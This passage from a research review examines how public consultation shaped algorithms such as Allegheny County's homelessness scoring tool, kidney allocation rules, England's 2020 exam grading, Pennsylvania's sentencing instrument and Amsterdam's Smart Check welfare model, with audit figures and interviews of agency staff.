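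The county's reply missed the participant's point that a hospital visit isn't always a sign of illness. The county treated this as a concern about bias and answered by comparing groups, such as men and women or Black and white applicants. But a model that treats every group alike can still count a night in a warm waiting room as a medical crisis. The promise that staff would use their judgment was more relevant, although strict eligibility rules leave staff little room to move anyone up the list.

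The county also cites the consultation to defend the tool. It explains in the FAQ that applicants can't opt out because its preliminary evaluation and "feedback from stakeholders" led it to believe that the tool assesses risk better than the old questionnaire. The participants couldn't have known that, because they had never seen the tool in use. The script didn't ask them about opting out either. This use of the consultation is the closest the county's record comes to participation-washing as Sloane and colleagues describe it.

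### What outside reviews found

Much like the participant, Castillo and colleagues asked whether hospital stays, emergency visits and jail bookings identify the people most at risk of homelessness, since some people at high risk might avoid all three. They warned that a model based on contact with services would misjudge anyone afraid to see a doctor. They cited the example of a hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness and so gave white patients priority over sicker Black patients.

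They nevertheless rated the concern as low, because they found only small differences by race, gender and veteran status. That test couldn't settle the question, since people who avoid hospitals belong to every group and their illnesses don't show up in the outcomes the auditors used to check the scores. Comparing the scores with later homelessness would have been more direct. The county published that comparison in 2026, and the original score did little better than chance.

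The auditors were more concerned about women. They calculated false-negative rates, meaning the share of people who had a predicted event but had not received a high score. Among single people who later had a psychiatric hospital stay, the tool missed 54% of the women and 41% of the men. For frequent emergency visits, it missed 57% of the women and 41% of the men.

In one place the auditors describe these gaps as less than 10 percentage points, although their own figures differ by 13 and 16 points. They considered a difference between groups a problem only if one rate was more than 50% higher than the other. By that standard, missing 61% of these women and 41% of the men would not have counted as a problem. The 50% threshold was the auditors' own value judgment. They still rated the risk to women as medium and advised the county to keep monitoring it. In the same month, the county wrote in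 its report on the focus groups that all analyses had found no discrimination except in favor of disabled people.

The auditors also had gaps in their knowledge. They advised the county not to score anyone under 18, because the data included so few minors. The county answered that unaccompanied children go into the child welfare system and never reach the housing list. The auditors could not study how staff worked with the tool because it wasn't in use yet. They interviewed one county manager and no applicants.

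In *DHS's Response to Eticas' Report* (2020), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services accepted most of the audit's advice. It promised to monitor the scores by gender, rebuild the model every year, keep consulting clients, and seek an outside evaluation in 2021 that would measure staff and client satisfaction.

The later record falls short of these promises. The county updated the model in November 2020, partly because the pandemic had made it less accurate, and didn't update it again until 2025. Its web page about the tool lists no study of client satisfaction. The county's January 2026 FAQ lists 14 stakeholder meetings, the last being a presentation to its homelessness board on May 26, 2020.

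The list may be incomplete. The county says providers, staff and local judges later gave their views on a related tool for mental health housing, which launched in 2023. But when the county revised the FAQ in 2026 to describe the new model, it could have added any later meetings about the housing tool.

Cheng and colleagues studied how racial disparities changed after the launch, using 6,542 assessments of single adults from January 2018 to March 2022. Under the old questionnaire, white applicants averaged 8.4 out of 16 and Black applicants 7.5. Under the new tool, Black applicants scored slightly higher, averaging 7.1 out of 10 compared with 6.6 for white applicants. People with high scores also became more likely to get into a housing program, which shows that staff used the new scores.

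But the racial gap in who got into a program did not close. Before the launch, 17.6% of white applicants and 14.5% of Black applicants enrolled. Afterward, the rates were 23.3% and 19.5%. There was no significant gap among people who received only the algorithm's score. Among those whom staff also assessed with the alternative questionnaire, 30.0% of white applicants and 15.4% of Black applicants enrolled.

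The county used the questionnaire to address people's concerns about missing records, and white applicants were about twice as likely to receive it. A reasonable response to one group's complaint may have helped keep another group at a disadvantage. But the evidence is weak. Only 399 people took the questionnaire, and the gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for differences in eligibility, such as chronic homelessness and veteran status. The pandemic also changed housing policy in the same months.

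### The 2025 update

The county began rebuilding the model in late 2024 and started using the new version in August 2025. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services published the details in a January 2026 methodology report. The training data grew from 9,213 assessments to 18,008, covering 2016 to mid-2024. Each component is now a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees and is harder to explain to an applicant than a list of weighted facts.

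The team also had to account for the tool's effect on its own training data. If the county houses the people with the highest scores, and housing keeps them out of jail, a model trained on the results may rate similar people as low risk. The team therefore trained the model only on people who had not been assigned housing, and gave more weight to those who resembled the people who had. For example, if eight out of ten similar applicants get housing, each of the other two can count as five people. Few applicants could be expected to comment on this adjustment.

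The county's other main change was to add a fourth outcome, any use of a shelter or contact with a street outreach team in the next 12 months. This outcome now makes up half the score, and each of the original three events makes up a sixth. The change was a value choice as well as a technical one. The table compares the AUCs of the two versions and the old questionnaire.

| Event within a year | Old questionnaire | 2020 version | 2025 version |
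|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric hospital stay | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Four or more emergency visits | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Jail booking | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Homelessness | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The 2020 version scored 0.54 for homelessness, barely above chance, and the county concedes that the tool was "not effectively prioritizing people who were at highest risk of homelessness".

Precision also improved. Among people who scored 8 to 10, the share who were homeless again within a year rose from 41% to 56%. This came with very little loss on other outcomes. In the same group, the rates of jail bookings and frequent emergency visits stayed at 28% and 34%, and the death rate went from 4.5% to 4.4%. The new version also did better in a trial on applicants from March to May 2025. Of those it scored 10, 19.0% used a shelter or met an outreach team within two weeks, compared with 15.2% of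 those the old version scored 10.

These averages don't show the large changes for individuals. Under the points system, each of the original three events is still worth up to 5 points, but homelessness is worth up to 15. The next table shows three invented applicants. Person A has a long record of emergency visits and jail. Person B has little contact with hospitals or jails but keeps returning to shelters. Person C sleeps in a tent and avoids hospitals, shelters and outreach workers.

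| | Emergency visits | Jail | Mental health | Old total | Homelessness | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Person B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Person C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Person A had 11 points to Person B's 3 under the old system, but now has 14 to B's 18. The software still converts the totals into scores from 1 to 10, so only the order matters here. Person B resembles the people who, according to one of Kuo and colleagues' participants, suffer quietly while the model favors those who cause problems for others. Person C may be suffering just as quietly, but used to be tied with B and is now 12 points behind.

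In 2020 the developers rejected outcomes like homelessness partly because their models for them had AUCs of only 0.66 to 0.72. The homelessness component the county adopted in 2025 has an AUC of 0.71 and is the least accurate of the four components, so better accuracy doesn't explain why the county changed its mind about predicting homelessness.

The county's argument for using it changed. The county cites evidence that its housing programs almost eliminate the risk of future homelessness, so the people most likely to become homeless again are also the ones a unit would help most. If so, someone with a 60% chance of returning to a shelter gains three times as much from a program as someone with a 20% chance. The original tool aimed to house the people at highest risk of harm, while the new one leans toward those who would benefit most, at least as measured by shelter and outreach records.

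Researchers can measure how well housing prevents homelessness, but counting a prevented return to a shelter three times as much as a prevented psychiatric crisis is a value judgment.

Women get a smaller share of the high scores under the new weights. Among single adults scoring 10, the group of single adults most likely to get a unit, women's share fell from 30% to 23%. Among families scoring 7 to 10, it fell from 83% to 71%. The county explains that men are more likely to be homeless again within a year (38%, compared with 26% of women). It concludes that the update "does not substantially shift the allocation of resources", although single women's share of the top scores fell by nearly a quarter.

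The shift is defensible if men are at greater risk. But women made up half of the people in the training data and, according to Castillo and colleagues, only about 37% of those in the county's 2018 homeless count. Women may find safe housing more often than men do. They may also stay in places the county doesn't count, such as a relative's sofa, and the county can't tell the two apart from shelter records. The methodology report doesn't give separate false-negative rates for men and women, the comparison the auditors had told the county to watch.

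### Which criticisms the figures support

The figures don't support going back to the old questionnaire. The 2020 version of the tool predicted all three of its target events better than the questionnaire did, and it was no worse at predicting homelessness. The questionnaire's AUCs for those three events match the ones published in 2020, so they probably come from an earlier group of applicants. Scores are also still associated with deaths. According to the 2026 FAQ, people in the top tenth of scores are about 2.1 times as likely to die within a year as everyone else.

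The AUC of 0.54 supports the general suspicion that hospital and jail records leave out something important, but it doesn't confirm the more specific criticisms. Participants talked mostly about untreated illness, violence and fear of hospitals, and hardly at all about who would return to a shelter. The county has published nothing on how many emergency visits are attempts to get out of the cold. The update only reduces the effect of those visits from a third of the score to a sixth.

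Kuo and colleagues' participants also expected the model to go out of date, and it probably did. At launch, its AUC was 0.83 for psychiatric stays and 0.79 for emergency visits. When the county tested the 2020 version on more recent data, the figures were 0.66 and 0.68. The newer test left out people who had been assigned housing, so aging may not explain the whole drop. The AUC for jail bookings didn't fall. The county had promised to rebuild the model every year but went almost five years without doing so.

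The objection about people who avoid services still applies, and with the new outcome it also covers people who avoid shelters and outreach teams. In the original technical report, the Centre for Social Data Analytics noted that about 85% of people assessed but not housed had no recorded contact with the homeless system in the next 12 months. The developers wrote that these people "appear" to have resolved their own problem. Some had surely found homes. Others may have been living in tents, where the outreach worker in Kuo and colleagues' study thought people's health was probably getting worse.

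The alternative questionnaire comes closer to addressing this, because it asks applicants whether they avoid or delay getting help when they're sick. But the developers chose and weighted its questions by how well the answers predicted hospital stays, emergency visits and jail bookings. If people who avoid help are also missing from those records, a truthful "yes" may add nothing to their score.

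Newcomers have a new reason to complain because the questionnaire still predicts only the original three events. Its AUC for homelessness is 55.3%, so it's almost useless for predicting the outcome that makes up half of everyone else's score. In its FAQ, the county nevertheless describes the two scores as comparable, and the higher one decides an applicant's place. The county also estimates there that about 5% of cases lack enough data for the algorithm. Cheng and colleagues found that staff used the questionnaire in 18% of cases, although some of those applicants needed it for other reasons.

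It's hard to tell how far the county has dealt with errors in individual records. Since 2025, its software has held back scores when the data or results look unusual compared with past patterns. That should catch a broken data feed from the jail, but probably not someone else's arrest in one applicant's file. Applicants depend on the online portal to find errors like that, and the county hasn't published how many homeless people use it or how often they find mistakes.

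It is also now unclear whether the model uses race. At launch it did not, so anyone who complained that it did was wrong. In the 2026 methodology report, however, the county lists race and ethnicity among the 30 demographic facts it considered for the new version, and the homelessness component uses 29 of them. Unless the list is mistaken, that component must use at least one of the two. But in the FAQ from the same month, the county says the model does not use race. Participants in Kuo and colleagues' study disagreed about whether it should, and applicants who want to comment on the question today can't be sure whether it already does.

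### Whether feedback led to the update

The county attributes the 2025 change to evidence about housing programs, and its documents don't show that community criticism caused it. The methodology report names the county analysts who wrote it, other contributors and subject-matter experts, and two professors who reviewed it, one of whom led the development of the original tool. The report doesn't mention any consultation with applicants or housing providers about the new outcome, its weight or the effect on women.

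Criticism may have had some influence that the documents don't record. County staff checked the comic strips that Kuo and colleagues used in their interviews, and some providers contacted the county afterward to ask for improvements. So before the county began the update, it had several chances to hear that its proxies were missing people. But the change that partly answers this criticism may have had other causes, and the county has given one.

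## Other public consultations on algorithms and their results

One county's record is too little evidence to judge how consultations usually turn out. The broadest evidence comes from environmental policy, where researchers have compared hundreds of cases. For algorithms, there are only accounts of individual consultations, four of which are detailed enough to follow from the first proposal to the final decision.

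### Hundreds of environmental decisions

When agencies began to involve the public more in environmental decisions, critics feared that people would ignore the science and bargain their way to a convenient answer. Thomas Beierle checked this fear against 239 published case studies in *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (working paper 2000, journal article 2002). Researchers recorded more than 100 attributes of each case in a standard form so that they could compare very different cases.

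In most cases, there was evidence that participants had improved on the status quo and contributed new information, ideas or analysis. Most groups also had adequate access to scientific and technical help. Processes that aimed for consensus scored higher on quality than those that did not. Beierle concluded that there should be little concern about low-quality decisions.

This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy, because a decision can improve on the status quo and still be worse than what the agency's experts would have chosen alone. The researchers also relied on case studies, and some of the people who wrote them probably liked the process they were describing. The result for consensus could partly reflect reverse causation, since groups agree more easily when the problem has a good solution.

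Beierle and Cayford used the same 239 cases to judge participation against five goals: bringing public values into decisions, improving the quality of those decisions, resolving conflict, building trust and educating the public. An agency could build trust and educate the public without changing its decision, so a consultation that scores well overall may still be what Sloane and colleagues call participation-washing.

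The National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, reviewed the wider evidence a few years later. Its *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008) concluded that when agencies do participation correctly, it improves the quality of federal environmental decisions and makes them more legitimate to the people affected. But the council warned that participation done poorly has sometimes done more harm than good, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Research Council* (2008).

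A finding that participation works when done well is almost impossible to refute unless someone defines "well" in advance. The council did name some conditions, two of which appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*: the agency must be committed to using what it hears, and it matters a great deal who has the power to define the questions. Both conditions can be checked in an algorithm's history.

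The environmental findings apply only partly to algorithms. People who live beside a polluted river can see some of the problem, but an applicant can't see an algorithm's error rates unless the agency publishes them. Most of Beierle's groups had technical help, but the 29 shelter residents in Allegheny County's focus groups did not. Some environmental disputes have a solution that leaves everyone better off, which is harder to find when an algorithm ranks people for something scarce, such as a kidney.

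### Ranking patients for kidneys

More than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney, and a national algorithm matches about 15,000 kidneys from dead donors to patients each year. These figures come from a talk by David Robinson, whose book *Voices in the Code* covers how the algorithm changed between 2004 and 2014. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the algorithm's rules. Its bylaws require that transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their families hold at least a quarter of the seats on the board that approves those rules.

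In the early 2000s the algorithm often gave a young, healthy kidney to an old patient, who was likely to die while it still worked. Younger patients got older kidneys and later needed a second transplant. The first proposed fix was to rank patients by life years from transplant (LYFT), which is how much longer each person would live with the kidney than on dialysis. A patient who would gain 12 years from a kidney would rank ahead of one who would gain 5, however long the second had waited.

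The network's contractor held a public forum on the idea in Dallas on February 8, 2007. About 200 people attended and another 150 joined online or by phone, according to *Kidney Allocation and Age* (2007), a post on a transplant blog. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, a separate organization, had simulated the new rule and charted who would gain and lose, so participants didn't have to work out the formula's consequences themselves. The share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would rise from 7% to 23%, and the share going to people in their fifties would fall by about half.

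Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer, was the first speaker who was neither a doctor nor a PhD. He had an inherited disease that slowly destroys the kidneys, and had put off needing a transplant by looking after himself. He argued that the rule would penalize him for this, and his daughters too, who had inherited the disease. Another patient with the disease, Norma Knowles, asked a reporter why five years of an older person's life should matter less than nine years of a younger person's.

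A reply on the blog said that the formula counted every year of adult life equally. It did, but younger patients usually have more years to gain, so the formula still favored them. Knowles understood the rule well enough and objected to its goal. Other critics did get facts wrong. A newspaper columnist defended the existing system for choosing the person with the greatest need, but that system had no measure of medical urgency. Not all older patients objected. A 70-year-old with failing kidneys commented under the post that a younger person should be ahead of her in line.

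Robinson's accounts differ on how quickly the objections took effect. In his talk, he says that the network abandoned the pure life-years approach after the Dallas meeting. In a later panel discussion (Hendrix 2023, *Voices in the Code*), he says that LYFT remained the main proposal until 2009 and that the network rejected it partly because of objections like Grawe's. The second version is more plausible because a request for comments reproduced by Living Donors Online shows that the network was still choosing among three concepts after another public forum in January 2009.

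The next plan was to give the best 20% of kidneys to the patients likely to live longest and match the other 80% by age. This would have kept each age group's chance of a transplant about the same. The network dropped the plan because the age matching looked like illegal age discrimination. The third plan, which took effect on December 4, 2014, went back to allocating the 80% mostly by waiting time.

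It also changed how the network counted waiting time. Waiting time used to start when a doctor put the patient on the list, which favored people with good health care. It now starts when the patient begins to need dialysis, even if they join the list later. Afterward, the gap in transplant rates between racial groups narrowed considerably. The new rule helped people who had joined the list late, who were probably also less likely to have attended a forum in Dallas.

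Robinson describes people who changed each other's minds over ten years and were eventually worn down enough to accept a compromise. He doesn't claim that they all came to agree. The circumstances were also unusual, because dialysis patients spend about 12 hours a week in medical settings and some activists had a personal physician who also worked on the policy. Homeless applicants rarely have that kind of access to the people who design a housing score.

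Even ten years of debate left out geography, one of the biggest sources of unfairness. The country was divided into zones, and median waits for a kidney differed more than twofold between groups of states, yet Robinson found almost nothing about geography in thousands of pages of records. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New York patient who needed a lung, sued because a donor lung from nearby New Jersey could go to someone farther away. Within days, the lawsuit forced the network to replace the lung zones with circles around the donor's hospital. A patient who accepted the network's agenda could have commented at every stage without anyone mentioning the zones.

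### Letting the public weight the criteria

The network has since tried a more structured way of collecting opinions. It plans to replace its categories of patients with a single score that adds up several criteria, an approach it calls continuous distribution. To help decide how much each criterion should count, in early 2022 it asked patients, professionals and other members of the public to take part in an online exercise. The exercise used the analytic hierarchy process, which turns a series of comparisons between pairs of criteria into weights.

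A hypothetical participant compares three criteria. She considers matching difficulty twice as important as waiting time, waiting time three times as important as years gained, and matching difficulty six times as important as years gained. Her answers are consistent with a ratio of 6:3:1, so the weights are 60%, 30% and 10%. People's answers are often inconsistent, in which case the method finds the weights that best fit all of them.

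A second participant gives 60% to waiting time and 30% to matching difficulty. Each of two patients has a rating from 0 to 100 on every criterion, and a patient's score is the weighted sum of these ratings.

| | Matching difficulty | Waiting time | Years gained | Score, first participant | Score, second participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 20 | 90 | 30 | 42 | 63 |
| Patient B | 60 | 30 | 80 | 53 | 44 |

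Patient B scores higher under the first participant's weights, and Patient A scores higher under the second's. If the network averages the two sets of weights, Patient A wins by 52.5 to 48.5. Averaging can therefore pick a winner even when people are evenly split, and the result depends on who took part.

The result also depends on how the committee converts facts into ratings. Suppose ten years of waiting earns the top rating of 100, so Patient A gets 90 for nine years and Patient B gets 30 for three. If the committee raises the top of the scale to 20 years, those ratings fall to 45 and 15. With the same average weights, B now beats A by about 42 to 32 and gets the kidney, although nobody has changed their mind about how important waiting is. Participants who don't know the scales therefore can't know how their answers will affect the outcome.

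According to OPTN (2022), comments on the exercise generally supported the project and its method, and added detail about particular criteria. The committee uses the answers to help choose weights but isn't bound by them.

A newer approach could deal with the problem of abstract criteria. Pivo and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, cut the time needed to simulate a year of kidney allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. They simulated 50,000 policies and built a website where committee members could compare the results. If patients had a similar tool, they could react to who would get a kidney, as the people in Dallas did, instead of saying in the abstract whether waiting is twice as important as another factor.

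The kidney score was still under development when that paper appeared in September 2025, and its status in 2026 is unclear. So the public's 2022 answers may not have affected any patient yet.

### Exam grades in England

Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, gave the public two weeks to comment on its plan for awarding grades in 2020, compared with the ten years of the kidney debate. The government had canceled that summer's exams because of the pandemic, and students needed grades by August to take up university places. Under the plan, schools would submit the grade that teachers thought each student would have achieved and a ranking of students in each subject. Ofqual would then use statistics to make grades comparable across schools.

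The consultation ran from April 15 to April 29. FE News' *Open consultation* (2020) shows that respondents had a 68-page paper and a 19-page review of research on equality to read. They could comment on the aims and principles of the statistical method, but they couldn't see a simulation of its effects on different kinds of students or the finished model, which Ofqual published on the day students got their A-level results.

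Ofqual received more than 12,000 responses from students, parents, teachers, schools and exam boards. Some were from specialists. In its response, *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020), the large exam board AQA strongly supported collecting teachers' grades and rankings, and asked Ofqual to tell schools which records to keep in case anyone questioned those grades or rankings. Other respondents objected to the principle, saying that a student's grade shouldn't depend on how earlier students at the same school had done, and that the method would hold back schools whose results were improving.

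For example, at a hypothetical school, 10% of students have got an A in history in recent years. This year the teacher predicts As for 5 of the 20 students. If this year's class did about as well on previous exams as earlier classes, the model gives As only to the students ranked first and second and lowers the other three to a B. The student ranked third may be better than anyone the school has taught in years, but the calculation cannot take that into account.

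Ofqual's *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020) sets out the regulator's decisions. To reduce uncertainty for students, its board decided early, on May 4, whether younger students could get a grade and how people studying outside a school could get one. The regulator also considered whether to allow for schools with improving results and whether to correct for bias in teachers' grades. But it kept the central idea of tying a school's grades to its past results and made no allowance for improvement.

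On August 13, 2020, nearly 40% of A-level grades in England were lower than the grades teachers had given. Ofqual's model relied more on teachers' grades in very small classes, which are more common in private schools, so private school students were less likely to have their grades lowered. Students protested, and on August 17 the government and Ofqual switched to giving each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade.

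The respondents who objected to using schools' past results had identified the main unfairness almost four months earlier, without needing statistics. But their warning didn't settle what to do instead. The statisticians were right that using teachers' grades was also a problem. Those grades were well above those of previous years, so accepting them made the results less comparable with other years and left some universities with more students than they had planned for.

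A longer consultation might have helped, but Ofqual had little time. It could still have shown people a few worked examples, such as an outstanding student at a school with weak results. A principle like fairness between schools is easy to support before people see which student loses a grade because of it. The government reversed the decision only after real students had lost grades.

### Pennsylvania's sentencing tool

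In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to create a risk assessment for judges to use at sentencing. Lawmakers hoped to reduce the prison population by finding people who could safely get an alternative punishment. The commission held many hearings and was still arguing with the public about the assessment in 2019.

The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing (2018) printed its proposed sentencing instrument in an annex to its notice, so the public could read the actual proposal. It announced three hearings and said it expected to adopt the instrument on June 14, 2018. The commission missed that date and in December held another round of hearings on a revised version, including more than two hours of testimony in Philadelphia. Advocates still criticized the tool, according to WITF's *Algorithm to reform criminal sentencing in Pa. faces deluge of criticism*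 (2018).

A third round followed in August 2019. Anyone could testify, but the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing asked people who hadn't registered at least five business days ahead to bring 30 copies of their testimony, which is harder for someone who has just left prison than for a law school. WHYY's *Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms* describes public defenders and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) as leading the opposition. They argued that the tool could discriminate by race and that it might be impossible to create a fair one. Most of these speakers were professionals who knew the courts well, though they weren't statisticians.

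The objections had some effect. The AI Now Institute, a research group that had submitted comments twice in 2018 with a law center at New York University, opposed the tool but acknowledged that the commission had tried to address people's concerns in its latest revisions (AI Now Institute, 2019). According to the list of documents on the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment* page, in 2019 the commission's staff studied three ways of dealing with gender and the effect of moving the cut-off for "high risk", and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed the tool.

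The commission also narrowed the score's purpose. In the version it adopted, a low or high score mainly signals that the judge should get a fuller report on the person before sentencing. The commission approved this version by seven votes to two on September 5, 2019. WITF's *New risk analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019) reports that critics continued to object to its reliance on people's criminal records, which partly reflect where the police make arrests. The instrument is dated July 1, 2020.

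The ACLU of Pennsylvania says that thousands of Pennsylvanians spoke out against risk assessment at sentencing over more than three years. This is a campaigner's count and doesn't show what most residents thought. However many opponents turned up, the commission could not do what they most wanted and drop the tool, because the legislature had ordered it to create one and only the legislature could withdraw the order. The hearings were therefore about how to design something that many of the speakers didn't want at all, which is the mismatch Wynne complains about.

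### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had more freedom to drop its algorithm. When someone applies for welfare in the city, a caseworker decides whether the application looks suspicious enough to investigate. An investigator can then ask for bank records or visit the person's home without warning. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began to develop Smart Check, a model that would choose which applications to investigate. The city hoped to bother fewer people and catch more errors.

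Amsterdam had good reason to expect distrust. That same year, it emerged that the Dutch tax authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud in an investigation that used an algorithm. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by journalists at three outlets, describes how the city tried to do better.

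In the fall of 2021, Amsterdam city staff presented their plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates. According to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, they explained the model's purpose, its data and variables, their analysis of bias and how staff's work would change. The members asked questions, met with the city twice more and then deliberated on their own, a far more extensive consultation than the Allegheny focus groups had.

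In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It considered the use of year of birth and similar variables discriminatory. It said the city was using algorithms on residents' data without enough openness or democratic control. It also thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The figure behind the last objection is roughly consistent with the city's other figures. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of cases, and fewer than half of the investigations found a problem, which would be about 3% of all applications, or about 50 out of 1,600. Whether finding those 50 justifies scoring everybody is a value judgment, but the council had the facts it needed to make it.

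The city removed age and some other variables, then went ahead. The council had stopped cooperating after six months. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said the council was never going to support Smart Check because its members were too emotional about the benefits system. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission, and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project.

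The finished model used 15 facts about each person, such as their assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. Even so, the first version was biased against migrants when the city tested it in 2022. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained detailed results and explain them in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| First version of the model | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
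|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of every 100 applicants | 35 | 53 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of every 100 applicants | 14 | 18 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

The second row suggests that the model treated other nationals worse, because more of them would be wrongly investigated. The third row suggests the opposite, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. The city chose the second row as its definition of fairness because it thought the burden of wrongful investigations should fall evenly. That choice is sensible, but it is a value judgment about the people being investigated. Neither the city's account nor the journalists' mentions the city consulting the Participation Council about it.

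To even out the second row, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western nationals who had deserved investigation and less to non-Western nationals who had, and did the reverse for people who hadn't deserved it. In tests this removed almost all of the gap between the two groups. (It made the model worse for full-time parents, whom it already flagged wrongly more often than other people.)

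The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. Bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. The model also led to more investigations, though the city had wanted fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports suspects the threshold was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, compared with a small fraction of real applicants.

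The city described the pilot more favorably, reporting that the model appeared to do better than the old method and that false positives fell, although it found the analysis of bias inconclusive. The journalists' account deserves more weight because they had the results for each group, but the city ran the calculations for them and couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures. The national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists Smart Check as out of use since September 2023 but doesn't explain why the city stopped using it. The entry still describes the model as fairer and more effective than staff.

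Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. He said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed so much bias. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The Participation Council was right to expect discrimination, and the experts who gave their approval didn't prevent it. But the council's members didn't predict which groups would suffer, and removing the variables they objected to didn't solve the problem. They also couldn't have been expected to notice the threshold. Their most useful advice was on whether to run the experiment at all, and the city took that advice only after a failed pilot.

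Stopping did not make the welfare system fair either, because the city has gone back to relying on its caseworkers, and its own check found that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, said the council had always called the existing process discriminatory.

Amsterdam has since abolished the council. The decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) cites an evaluation that found the arrangement wasn't working properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check. A year later the city created a replacement with 6 to 12 members. Under the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), the city must give the new council adequate information in good time and explicitly weigh its advice, but can still reject it. Former members of the old council can't join, which gives new people a chance to serve but excludes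 the residents who know most about what happened with Smart Check.

### Timing, information and power

| Case | When people could comment | What they could see | Effect on the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | On successive proposals over about ten years | The formulas, and simulations of who would gain and lose | Helped end the plan to rank by life years |
| Exam grades | For two weeks, nearly four months before results | Aims and principles, but no finished model | Little change to the statistical method |
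| Sentencing | In several rounds before adoption | The full instrument and staff research | Delay and revisions, but the tool stayed |
| Smart Check | More than a year before the pilot | Data, variables and an analysis of bias | Some variables removed; advice to stop rejected |

Early consultation helped mainly when the basic plan could still change. The kidney patients could object to the goal before the network committed to it. Pennsylvania's critics had years to object, but the legislature had decided the basic question before the first hearing. Amsterdam consulted its council well before the pilot but treated the decision to have the project as settled.

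The kind of information seems to matter more than the amount. Ofqual's respondents had 87 pages to read and Pennsylvania's had the whole instrument, but the charts in Dallas showed people who would lose, which was what they most needed to know. Making those charts required money and an independent team of analysts. Amsterdam's council also got a careful explanation, but the model's worst faults appeared only after the council had given its advice. An agency that consults only once, before testing, will miss objections to whatever the tests find.

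None of the four groups could block a design alone. The kidney patients came closest, with a guaranteed quarter of the board's seats, but a court settled the question of geography. Ministers and the regulator withdrew the exam grades, and one elected official ended Smart Check. Public objections may have made those decisions easier to take or harder to avoid, but that influence doesn't appear in a list of changes an agency made after a consultation.

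These cases are well known for reasons that make them unrepresentative. Robinson chose the kidney algorithm because its makers had included patients unusually well. Ofqual's consultation would be obscure if the grades had not been withdrawn. Pennsylvania had organized opponents who published their objections, and the journalists could study Smart Check because Amsterdam, unlike other cities they had investigated, handed over its records at once. If a caseworker complained about a bad variable, there would probably be no public record of whether the agency quietly fixed it or ignored the complaint. The four cases therefore show that public feedback can change an algorithm or fail to, but not how often either happens.

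## What officials and residents say in interviews and surveys

Public records show what an agency changed after a consultation, but they rarely show why it rejected other suggestions or why some agencies never consulted anyone. The managers and analysts who run these projects know more about the reasons. Kuo and colleagues heard about officials' skepticism only secondhand, from outreach workers, but other researchers have interviewed decision-makers directly. Surveys also give some idea of how much say residents want.

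### Why agencies involve the public so little

For *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) looked for US state, city and county agencies that had used, dropped or considered AI tools in human services. They found 19 and emailed a senior person at each. Four replied and three took part. Contacts at those three then put the researchers in touch with 16 people: six agency leaders, six staff who built or analyzed the tools, two supervisors of frontline staff and two frontline workers.

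Each session lasted 90 minutes. Participants described how their agency had decided whether to build or buy AI tools, then listed what future decisions should take into account. They seldom mentioned obstacles to community involvement until the second task, probably because there was so little involvement to describe. One agency had an outside research committee that commented on the ethics of its tools and included parent advocates and people who had been in foster care. Another agency had no such arrangement, and some of its staff planned to ask colleagues elsewhere in the agency how to begin.

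A leader who managed a team of developers said that people with no technical background may sit in a meeting and "just not have any idea of what the conversation is." A researcher at one of the agencies had instead seen well-intentioned analysts fail to hear or understand what local people were telling them.

Other obstacles were practical. Staff didn't know whom to invite, whether they could pay them, or how to build a network of people willing to comment. They thought they would have to hold meetings in the evening or at weekends. One employee worried about the emotional burden, since the agency would be asking people to dwell on services that might have harmed them, which is much more than it asks of its own staff. The same employee said that letting the community help shape a predictive model "still feels a little foreign" in government.

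Only one of these reasons concerns what residents can understand, and even the leader who gave it was asking how to run a meeting that everyone could follow. Kuo and colleagues' comic strips are one answer, but their 21 sessions took about 38 hours, not counting the time to draw the strips and recruit people. An agency that has assigned nobody to this work won't have that much time for it.

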